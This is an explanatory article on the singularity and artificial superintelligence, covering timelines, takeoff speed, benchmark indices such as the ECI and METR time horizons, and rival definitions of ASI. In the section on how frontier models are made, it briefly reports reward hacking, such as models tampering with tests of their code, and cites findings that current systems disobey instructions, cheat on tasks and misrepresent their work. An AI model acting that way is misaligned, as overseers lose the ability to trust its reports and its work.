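# The singularity and artificial superintelligence: meanings, takeoff speed and the fear of losing control

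## Timelines, takeoff and how AI progress is measured

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains. Nobody has built it. Many researchers expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to come first, meaning AI that roughly matches humans across most cognitive tasks. Some of them also expect AI at about that level to take over the work of improving AI, after which progress would be too fast for people to follow or direct. "The singularity" is a loose name for the point at which this happens, though the term has several distinct meanings.

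Debate about superintelligence centers on two questions that people often confuse. The first is when AI will reach a stated level of ability, and a forecast of that date is called a timeline. The second is how long AI would then take to go from roughly human level to far beyond it, a transition called the takeoff. Answering either question requires some understanding of how developers make AI models and how to tell whether one model is better than another.

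### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. Its developers start with a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, and a network with billions of adjustable numbers. A training program gradually changes those numbers to make the network better at predicting the next piece of text. A network that predicts well has learned grammar, many facts and some ability to reason, but it does not yet reliably do what a user asks.

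Developers then train it further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, an automatic check or a human rater scores the attempts, and the training program makes the better-scoring approaches more likely. The policy paper *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, connects recent progress in mathematics and coding with this kind of learning. In both fields a computer can check an answer quickly. The method is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as when a scientist picks a new line of research, and this difference appears in nearly every measurement of current models.

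Feedback is also a main tool of alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend. But training strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score, even if it isn't what the developers want. For example, a model can learn to pass a test of its code by tampering with the test, which researchers call reward hacking. Chan and colleagues note that current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work.

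### Compute, algorithmic efficiency and the steps of AI R&D

All this takes compute, the computing power that developers use to train models, run them for customers or their own researchers, and test research ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models these three uses separately because a shortage of compute for any one of them could slow progress. A company with a fixed stock of chips has to divide it among them. *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, reports that the AI computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has been doubling about every nine months (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

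Better methods also reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of that compute, so it doubles when the compute needed falls by half. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Between then and 2026, algorithmic progress cut the compute needed to match GPT-2's accuracy at predicting text by a factor of 700, or about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, efficiency doubles roughly every nine months. GPT-2 is tiny by present standards, however, and Cunningham and colleagues say that a fuller account would also cover what models can do beyond predicting text and allow for improvements whose value depends on the size of the model.

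Hardware improvements usually take years of manufacturing and construction to have an effect, as Chan and colleagues point out, but a company can use a better model in its own research almost immediately. For this reason, much of the argument about takeoff concerns software alone.

AI R&D is the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. It starts with an idea, such as a change to the network's design or a new kind of practice problem. Engineers turn the idea into code and run experiments, mostly on small models, because testing every idea at full size would cost far too much. The ideas that hold up go into the large training run, which can last three months or more. Developers then test the model's abilities and safety, and use the results to come up with the next round of ideas. AI systems already do a growing share of this work, especially the coding. How much time that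 saves depends on the step. For example, an AI that writes code in minutes does not by itself shorten a three-month training run.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Researchers usually compare models using a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule. Each benchmark is informative only for a while, because every model scores near zero at first and the best ones all score near the top a few years later, or lately a few months later. Tracking progress over a long period therefore requires combining many benchmarks.

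The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this for 41 of them, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Its method, set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), resembles one from educational testing that lets examiners compare pupils who sat different exams. Each model gets a capability, C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, which expresses how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The expected score is then

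expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

so that a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should get half marks. A statistical program looks for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known results together. The models that have taken several benchmarks supply the links between them. The numbers on the scale are a convention: Epoch AI places Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from the company Anthropic, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, at 150.

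Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. The slope is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. A model that rises from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. For a model at 174, the same formula gives about 91% on WeirdML and more than 99% on ARC-AGI. At that level, ARC-AGI scores hardly differ between models, so comparing models requires harder benchmarks.

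The index's single score hides uneven abilities. Most people find abstract puzzles easy and do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models have shown the reverse pattern. No single scale can rank people and models correctly on both. Benchmarks are also much tidier than jobs. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none of them, including the two that lead the index, met the standard the group expects of an employee.

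A deeper objection comes from Lewis (2026), who argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal steps like a thermometer's degrees. If he is right, a rise from 160 to 170 may not be as large an improvement as one from 140 to 150, and claims that progress is speeding up depend in part on the choice of scale. This matters more for takeoff than for timelines, because a forecaster can predict when AI will reach a given score without knowing how much improvement each point represents, but estimates of takeoff speed depend on it.

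### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a unit with a plainer meaning. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to carry out tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent, which is a model with tools for things like running code, then attempts each task six times. Staff check for reward hacking and correct the scores. They then fit a curve of the agent's success rate against human time, and the time horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%.

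GPT-5's success rate fell to 50% on tasks that take a person about 2 hours and 17 minutes. That time measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long GPT-5 worked, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. GPT-5's chance of success also varied among tasks of similar length. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

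The measure became well known because of its trend. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated that time horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. A forum post from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, put the doubling time for newer models at about three and a half months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. It also reported that the ECI had begun to rise about twice as fast in early 2024. The post suggested that the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning explained much of the change and predicted that the effect would wear off by 2027.

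The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The estimates are also weaker for long tasks, because only 31 of the 228 tasks in the suite METR introduced in January 2026 would take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026). Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released soon afterwards, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR treats estimates above 16 hours on that suite as unreliable.

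The same proportional increase in task length can add a little or a lot of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks with 26 AI models and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard. Above thirty minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases in length.

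METR's tasks leave out work that is not self-contained or that a computer cannot score. METR compares its two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer with no knowledge of the project could do in two hours, and warns that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate every job. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam (2026) compares extrapolated benchmark horizons with those OpenAI and Google report for their own internal work, both for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. He puts the gap at a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. That is far too large to ignore, although some of it may come from the extrapolation, because the benchmark horizons are themselves estimates derived from ECI scores.

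METR published an updated version of the test in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). It includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful.

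### Two imagined futures

If AI reaches human level in 2028 and the takeoff lasts ten years, superintelligence arrives in 2038. If AI instead reaches human level in 2040 and the takeoff lasts one year, superintelligence arrives in 2041. The first scenario has the slower takeoff but reaches superintelligence sooner because its timeline is shorter.

The first future leaves about two years to prepare for human-level AI. Developers' safety methods will still be close to today's by then, and a student who starts a doctorate now will finish too late to help prepare. After 2028, there is a decade to learn from experience. Researchers can study human-level systems directly, and governments can pass laws and amend them if they fail. If each new model needed its own three-month training run, and the runs followed one another without a break, developers would complete about forty in that decade, with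 a chance to correct mistakes after each.

The second future allows fourteen years of preparation, enough to train a generation of specialists or negotiate a treaty, but nobody has yet seen the systems they would be preparing for. The takeoff then lasts one year, which leaves time for about four training runs. If a parliament started work on a statute when the takeoff began and took two years to pass it, the takeoff would already have been over for a year. Rules would therefore have to exist beforehand, with agreed signs that bring them into force. Chan and colleagues recommend this approach for an intelligence explosion, their term for AI-driven progress that packs years of advances into months or less.

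Extending the trend in the ECI or the time horizon gives a rough timeline for AI progress. It is less help in predicting the speed of takeoff, which depends on whether the trend would change once AI did most of the research.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the ECI in November, higher than the earlier trend predicted, and shares the top of the index with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. In a June progress report, METR (2026) found that AI agents complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress is easy to verify, but do markedly worse on tasks that require strategic judgment. METR (2026) also examined Claude Mythos 5.2, another new Anthropic model, before its release. METR judged the model a substantial step up on verifiable tasks and thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that it could fully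 automate AI R&D.

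## What people mean by "the singularity"

Writers on technology use "the singularity" in at least five ways. It can mean the end of human life as we know it, a limit on what people can predict, a long acceleration of technology, an intelligence explosion, or the moment when a quantity in an equation becomes infinite. A person can accept one of these ideas and reject another, and some contradict each other.

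### The end of human affairs as we know them

The earliest known account of a singularity in human history is in *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary of Ulam's fellow mathematician. Ulam recalled a conversation about how technology and ways of life were changing ever faster. He wrote that the change seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" after which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue".

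Ulam wrote only that one sentence about the idea. He was paraphrasing von Neumann, although later writers often present the words as von Neumann's own. He did not explain what would end or what would cause it to end, and nothing in the sentence requires machines smarter than people. Just before it, he mentions von Neumann's worry that people might come to value science less. In *Can We Survive Technology?*, von Neumann described a crisis in which technological progress had outgrown a small and badly organized world.

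Ulam's readers were mathematicians, who use "essential singularity" for a point near which a function behaves so wildly that it comes as close as you like to every possible value, rather than simply growing toward infinity. If Ulam or von Neumann chose "essential" for its technical sense, the phrase suggests unpredictability more than speed, but the obituary doesn't make clear whether either did.

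### A horizon of prediction

The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge made unpredictability central to the idea of the singularity. He first used the idea in print in a magazine piece of January 1983, according to his own list of his writings, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. His fullest statement of it is *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a symposium sponsored by NASA, which defined the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

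In Vinge's account, the creation of minds greater than ours causes the singularity. These minds could come from AI, computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the brain. He thought von Neumann had meant ordinary progress, which without superhuman minds would bring only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

Vinge argued by analogy with evolution. Natural selection solves a problem by trying out solutions in the world over many generations. Humans can imagine the results of an action before taking it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought that minds able to do this at much higher speeds would be as far from us as we are from other animals. He believed science fiction writers were the first to notice how hard this made the future to predict. Those who tried to extrapolate carefully from real technology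 kept running into "an opaque wall across the future".

Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI risk, illustrates the claim with Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion. To predict Deep Blue's moves, you would have to play chess as well as it did, but even a weak player could predict that Deep Blue would beat him. Similarly, people can sometimes predict that a superior mind will get its way without being able to predict how. Vinge went on to describe minds after the singularity that could copy and merge parts of themselves, so he did not treat that future as completely unpredictable.

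### Accelerating change

The inventor Ray Kurzweil describes the singularity as the steep part of a curve of technological progress that people can already draw. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) argues that each stage of evolution, biological or technological, supplies the tools for the next, so progress grows exponentially. Success also attracts more resources, which raises the growth rate itself. When one technology reaches its limits, another replaces it. Kurzweil counts five such technologies in computing, from the mechanical calculators of the 1890 US census to the integrated circuit.

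His best evidence is a comparison of 49 calculators and computers by the speed that $1,000 would buy. That speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. He also estimates that the overall rate of technical progress doubles about every decade. That estimate is much harder to check because technical progress as a whole, unlike computing speed, has no unit of measurement.

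If the rate of progress doubles every decade, a century contains about 14,800 years of progress at its first year's rate. Kurzweil expects the doubling to speed up as well, and puts the figure for the twenty-first century at about 20,000 years. In *The Six Epochs*, Kurzweil (2005) therefore defines the singularity as a future period in which technological change is so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly.

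He says explicitly that growth will stay finite and will look vertical only to people who have not merged with their technology, though he expects many to merge. He also thinks we can already say meaningful things about life after the singularity. But an exponential curve has no point where it turns steep. The apparent bend moves when the graph's scale changes, so the date of a singularity in this sense depends on how much change a person can follow.

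### Intelligence explosions and infinite quantities

The statistician I. J. Good introduced the term "intelligence explosion" in 1965 for the runaway improvement he expected once machines could design better machines. An intelligence explosion starts only when AI drives its own improvement, whereas Kurzweil's acceleration starts with the first living cells and needs no AI for most of its history. An intelligence explosion could also be uneven or stop. Yudkowsky expects it to produce minds far more powerful than ours and then run into physical limits.

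In a growth model, a singularity is a point in time at which a quantity becomes infinite. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of Kurzweil, traces the name of his singularity to such a point, but exponential growth never reaches one. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that the world would make twenty years of progress, at the rate of the year 2000, in fourteen years and another twenty in the next seven. The historian Bess, in *Appendix L*, continues that sequence to show that it becomes absurd. If every step took half as long as the one before, the steps would last 14, 7, 3.5 years and so on, adding up to 28 years, and progress would be infinite by 2028. Under Kurzweil's rule that the rate of progress doubles every decade, the steps take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. They keep getting shorter, but their total still grows without limit.

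The best-known mathematical singularity in human affairs concerned population. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to 24 historical estimates of world population. In *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, Shendruk (2026) explains that population was then doubling about every 30 years. On the curve, the doubling time would fall to five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025, and the population would become infinite on November 13, 2026.

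That day passed uneventfully. It was von Foerster's birthday, chosen as a joke, the biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. The calculation had a margin of five and a half years either way, so the uneventful day alone does not refute it. The stronger evidence against the formula is that the real population stopped following its curve in the 1990s, within about four decades of the prediction, although it had fitted almost two thousand years of earlier data.

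### Which meanings are compatible

Yudkowsky's 2007 essay sorts most of these ideas into three schools. Each has a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change | Progress follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive |
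| Event horizon (Vinge) | Minds better than ours will create a future stranger than most science fiction | Nobody less intelligent can predict anything about that future |
| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Smarter minds can design still smarter ones | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, and superintelligence follows quickly |

The core claims support each other. Accelerating technology makes it more likely that someone will build minds better than ours. Those minds could then improve themselves, and the result would probably be very strange to us.

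The strong claims conflict. If someone extended today's trend in computer chips to the year 2099, past the arrival of AI smarter than people, Vinge's school would object that nobody can forecast what such minds will do. Yudkowsky's school would object that these minds would work at the speed of electronics, so progress would be much faster than the old trend. Those two schools also disagree with each other, though Yudkowsky does not spell this out. His school predicts a rapid rise to superintelligence after smarter minds appear, while the strong version of Vinge's claim is that nobody can predict what happens after that point.

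A mathematical singularity fits badly with Kurzweil's finite growth but has something in common with Vinge's horizon. Von Foerster's equation gives a population for every date before the critical one but no usable answer afterward, so anyone relying on it would have to discard it. Ulam's sentence is vague enough to fit all the other meanings. Yudkowsky credits Vinge with coining the word, although Vinge's paper quotes Ulam's much earlier report.

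### How Sam Altman has used the word

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has moved between these meanings. In his June essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) wrote that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". The event horizon is an image from Vinge's school, but Altman's argument is much closer to Kurzweil's. He describes "one smooth curve" that looks vertical ahead and flat behind, and says that the singularity "happens bit by bit". He also makes forecasts, which he could hardly do if he meant that prediction was no longer possible. They include AI with novel insights in 2026 and possibly robots doing real-world tasks in 2027. He touches on the intelligence explosion too, and calls AI's help with AI research a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same.

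In July 2026 Altman told a podcast that "we're now, like, in the singularity". ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) interpreted this as a claim that AI could now improve itself, and so as a claim about an intelligence explosion. Altman does not say this in the remarks that ABC News quotes. He calls it the moment that he and others used to discuss, not seriously, at lunch, and expects it to be hugely positive. If he meant only that AI contributes to AI research, that was already true when he wrote his essay. If he meant that an intelligence explosion was under way, METR's later judgment that Claude Mythos 5.2 probably could not fully automate AI R&D is evidence against his claim, though it concerns another company's model.

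On a podcast released on December 6, Sam Altman said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity". *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that he found it hard to have strong intuitions about what models much smarter than people could do and could not confidently predict what 2029 would be like, which fits Vinge's meaning of the term. An edited Chinese transcript, *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜，下一代AI将发明过去无法发明的东西* (凤凰网, 2026), adds his view that history is no longer a reliable guide, which is close to the core claim of accelerating change. He also said that developers had not yet started "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement), and *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he wants them to agree on limits to it.

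Taken literally, Altman's three statements go backward, from being past the event horizon in 2025, to being in the singularity in July, to not quite being there in December. They are consistent only if he changed what he meant by "singularity". He may have had in mind both a gradual process that began years ago and a sharper stage, still to come, in which AI is fully in charge of its own improvement. That would reconcile the essay with the December podcast, but it would explain the July statement only if "in the singularity" referred to the gradual process.

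### The mathematics of 2026 as a test

A wave of mathematical discoveries by AI offers a way to compare the five meanings. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 were resolved in six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any one year was four. Few of the AI results were lucky counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

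If "the singularity" means the end of human affairs as we know them, mathematics has come close to one. On October 6, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the average cost at $100 to $1,000 per problem. Tim Santens, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), expected research mathematics to undergo "a massive transformation". The effect outside mathematics has been much smaller. The computer scientist Aaronson, writing about the release in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), knew of no direct practical implications, though he expected some to follow once people understood the new ideas.

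The field also became harder to predict. Two weeks before the release, Auffinger (2026) wrote in *Open problems, open mathematics* that no mathematician could predict where the field would be in two years, or even three months. djbinder calls the best models superhuman at solving open problems, so Vinge's cause is arguably present in this one field. But the models are not superior at everything within it. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI's model produced results on only 372 of about 4,000 problems. Mathematicians could also understand at least some of the proofs. In Proofs and Prompts, Roman Sauer describes finding one of his favorite techniques in the solutions to two very different problems.

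The count fits only part of Kurzweil's theory. The past was a poor guide, but the number of solved problems did not rise along a smooth curve. Thirty-two problems in six months is a rate of 64 a year, or 16 times the old record. If the rate of progress doubled once a decade, a 16-fold increase would take forty years. AI ability may still have improved smoothly. If many open problems are about equally hard for AI, steady improvement would lead it to solve them close together, as happens with benchmarks.

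There is less support for an intelligence explosion. Proving theorems speeds up AI research only if the results, or the abilities behind them, help people or machines build better AI. For example, the October release included a faster method for computing Fourier transforms, a standard operation in computing, but Aaronson did not expect anyone to use it in practice soon. The wave shows that AI can do some very difficult research, which is one requirement for an explosion, but it does not show that AI is improving itself.

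A mathematical singularity is impossible on this measure, because the number of problems solved cannot exceed the 100 on the list. At 64 problems a year, AI would solve the remaining 68 in about thirteen months. The supply of good new problems may also be limited. Willison (2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who warns that AI is using up fruitful open problems like a non-renewable resource and that researchers may stop sharing promising ideas as a result.

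### Whether the idea can be tested

Some critics see belief in the singularity as a kind of religion. The interviewer in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* compares Yudkowsky's beliefs with a prominent geneticist's belief in the resurrection of Jesus, and finds both preposterous. Much in the literature invites the comparison. Vinge imagines a universe full of "benevolent gods", and Kurzweil promises that people will live as long as they want. Yudkowsky complains that critics who dismiss the subject as "geek religion" have often overlooked all three of the schools he describes. He has a point, because a resemblance to religion does not show that a claim about technology is false, though it is a reason to check whether believers would accept any evidence against them.

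Sanders raises a more practical objection, that the singularity has no agreed measurable threshold. This is true of the word in general and of Ulam's version, because nobody has defined how much of human life must change. It is less true of the narrower meanings. Kurzweil's doubling times could prove wrong, as von Foerster's curve did. Vinge wrote that if the singularity were not going to happen, people would see hardware improvements level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate increasingly complex design work. A horizon of prediction could also show up in forecasting records, if experts' one-year forecasts got steadily worse.

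Many people would accept that an intelligence explosion had begun if a capability index rose as much in three months as it had in the previous three years, and AI had done most of the research. They could still argue about the index, given Lewis's objection that the steps on such scales are not equal in size.

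## What counts as artificial superintelligence

The most widely used definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He tentatively defined it as an intellect whose cognitive performance "greatly exceeds" that of humans "in virtually all domains of interest". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) reproduces this definition alongside many rival definitions of advanced AI. In an earlier version, published in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Bostrom described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills, wisdom and creativity in science. He left open whether it would be conscious and whether it would run on one computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue.

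### How much better, at what, and than whom

Bostrom doesn't specify how large a lead counts as "greatly", though a machine that only slightly outperformed the best human in every field would probably not qualify. "Virtually all" allows for some gaps, but he doesn't say how many. "Of interest" limits the domains to those that somebody cares about, and "cognitive" excludes physical skills such as gymnastics.

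Definitions of superintelligence differ most in whom they compare the machine with. Bostrom's 1998 definition used the best human brains, and I. J. Good's 1965 definition of an "ultraintelligent machine" required it to far surpass any person, however clever. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, sets a higher bar by requiring a system to be more capable than large organizations of people. OpenAI has described ASI as more intelligent than all humans put together, according to Fortune (2024).

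These standards differ greatly. A large drug company can design a vaccine, run its trials, satisfy the regulators and plan its manufacture, which the world's best immunologist cannot do alone. An AI that was much better than the best expert in every field, but could do only one expert's worth of work at a time, would meet Bostrom's standard but might still be less capable than the company.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

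*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, summarizes three forms he says superintelligence could take. One is a speed superintelligence, which does what a human mind does, only much faster. If an ordinary accountant's mind ran a thousand times faster, it would do a year's thinking in under nine hours. The outside world would seem so slow that a three-month training run would feel like a 250-year wait.

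A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, such as a hundred thousand AI agents that each check a different part of an operating system for flaws and share what they find. Adding members or organizing them better improves it, but only on work that divides into parts. In the guide's example of looking up a fact online, a person running ten times faster would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once would be only a bit faster than one.

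A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all. Bostrom compares this gap to the one between humans and other animals. A chimpanzee thinking a thousand times faster still could not follow a legal argument, and neither could a thousand chimpanzees. A quality superintelligence might grasp a theory of physics that no human could understand, however long they studied it.

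Speed alone fits Bostrom's definition of superintelligence least well. A fast but ordinary mind exceeds the best humans only where time can make up for talent, and an average composer given ten centuries might still not match Beethoven. Bostrom answers that each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others. A fast mind, for example, could use its extra time to design a better one. That is plausible only if the mind is good enough at AI research to succeed, which is a separate assumption.

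### AGI and the levels above it

Definitions of AGI are just as loose. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while other definitions refer to the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) compared nine such definitions and proposed replacing the single threshold with levels. Their scheme, from Google DeepMind, separates performance (how well a system does a task) from generality (how many kinds of task it does that well).

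| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
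| Superhuman | Better than all humans | The chess program Stockfish, the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold |

A general system is at a given level if it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. ASI is a general system at the top level. The percentiles are calculated only among people who have the skill in question, so a system that is Competent at writing English has to match the median among fluent, literate adults. In September 2023 the best chatbots were Emerging AGI, although they were already Competent at short essays and simple coding.

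This scheme makes it much clearer whom a system is being compared with, but it doesn't capture "greatly", because a system that narrowly beats the best human and one that wins by a huge margin both outperform 100% of people.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a model for forecasting AI progress, therefore has separate milestones for matching the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and for ASI. To count as ASI, an AI must be further ahead of the best humans than they are of the median professional, by a factor of two. The project measures the gaps in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread on a bell curve. If s is a position on that curve, the requirement is

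s(ASI) − s(best human) = 2 × (s(best human) − s(median professional))

Suppose the best person in a field is four standard deviations above the median, as about one person in 30,000 would be. An ASI must then be twelve standard deviations above the median. Fewer than one person in 10³² would be that good, and far fewer than 10³² people have ever lived, so the project imagines drawing unlimited people from parallel Earths. Its practical test is whether the AI, with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, could do 95% of remote jobs in the United States at this level. The forecasts use a cruder method, in which the model derives general abilities from AI R&D abilities by what the project calls a very rough translation.

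### Uneven abilities

The program Stockfish plays chess better than any human but can do almost nothing else. It is superhuman but narrow, so any definition of ASI that requires breadth would exclude it.

An AI that proves famous theorems but fails at ordinary office work is harder to classify. AI in December 2026 roughly fits this description, judging by the year's results in mathematics and Hong's trial of models on Epoch AI's own work. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes this pattern as "pockets" of high competence beside "holes" of high error. The holes can be hard to find because a small change in the wording of a request may turn success into failure.

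When an AI's abilities are uneven, whether it can do "virtually all" cognitive work depends heavily on how people count. An AI that is superhuman at 90 of 100 kinds of cognitive work and below average at the other ten would be an ASI if the threshold were 80%, but not if it were 95%. Morris and colleagues declined to set a percentage, though they expected it to be very high and probably below 100%. People can also disagree about the list itself, since counting mathematics as one kind of work gives a different total from counting algebra, geometry and number theory separately.

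*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving each AI system a cognitive profile instead of a single score. It divides cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning, attention and social cognition, and proposes testing AI systems and a large sample of adults on the same tasks. The profile would show what share of the people the system outperforms on each faculty. A score below the human median on any faculty would be a significant weakness.

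Burnell and colleagues compare AI with adults who have at least a high school education or the equivalent, a much easier standard than the skilled adults Morris and colleagues use. Outperforming 99% of such people at problem solving would not make an AI a leading scientist. Burnell and colleagues accept that even top scores on all ten faculties would need further scrutiny, because no practical sample captures everything people can do. They also found large gaps in the available tests, especially for learning, attention, social cognition and awareness of one's own thinking, so nobody could yet draw a reliable profile of this kind for a frontier model.

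The theorem prover is not an ASI by any of the broad definitions. It can still be important, because an AI can transform one field, or do serious damage in it, while being useless in others.

### A million copies, a corporation and science itself

Developers may soon be able to run a million copies of an AI that is a competent researcher. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. If that continued for six years, developers could run a million copies of each AI running today, provided that each copy needed no more computing than the original and that they used the increase to run copies.

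Suppose there are a million copies of an AI system, each only Competent on Morris and colleagues' scale. Whether the group is superintelligent depends on what a million copies can do that one cannot. They would finish a huge amount of work that can be divided among them, such as checking every published proof in a field. It is less clear that they would have better ideas than a single copy.

The history of science is some evidence on whether adding scientists speeds up progress, though readers of *Superintelligence 5* disagreed about how to interpret it. One had compared four lists of major advances and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He guessed that the number of scientists had grown about as much, which would mean that adding scientists achieved almost nothing. He blamed poor organization, saying that scientists cannot keep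 up with one another's work. Another reader, who had worked on graphene, replied that the easy discoveries are made first, and that each of his own experiments had to be much more complicated than the last. He also doubted, surely correctly, that shrinking science to its size in the 1700s would leave progress unchanged.

If the trouble is organization, AI copies could do much better than people, because they might share memories and goals. If the remaining ideas are harder to find, sharing memories would help less. Identical copies also lack an advantage of human teams, whose members know different things and approach problems differently.

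Corporations and the scientific community already do things that no individual can, but Bostrom does not count them as superintelligences. He argues that they are not intellects, and that they do much worse than a single brain in many fields. Nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community", for example. The reading-group guide gives a similar example. When someone steals chewing gum from a Target store, the company responds only as fast as an employee does, and any cleverness the company adds comes from procedures it already had.

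This argument somewhat weakens the case for calling the million copies superintelligent. A conversation with one of them might be no better than a conversation with one competent researcher. To be superintelligent in Bostrom's sense, the group would have to combine its members' abilities quickly enough to outperform a single member in nearly every field, including conversation. The case is stronger under Genewein and colleagues' standard, which concerns what organizations can do.

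### No agreed order and no agreed units

Even a complete set of test results would not be enough to determine how intelligent an AI is. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) identifies two obstacles. The first is that there is no agreed way to rank systems. If one AI is better at physics and another at negotiation, ranking them requires deciding how much each ability counts.

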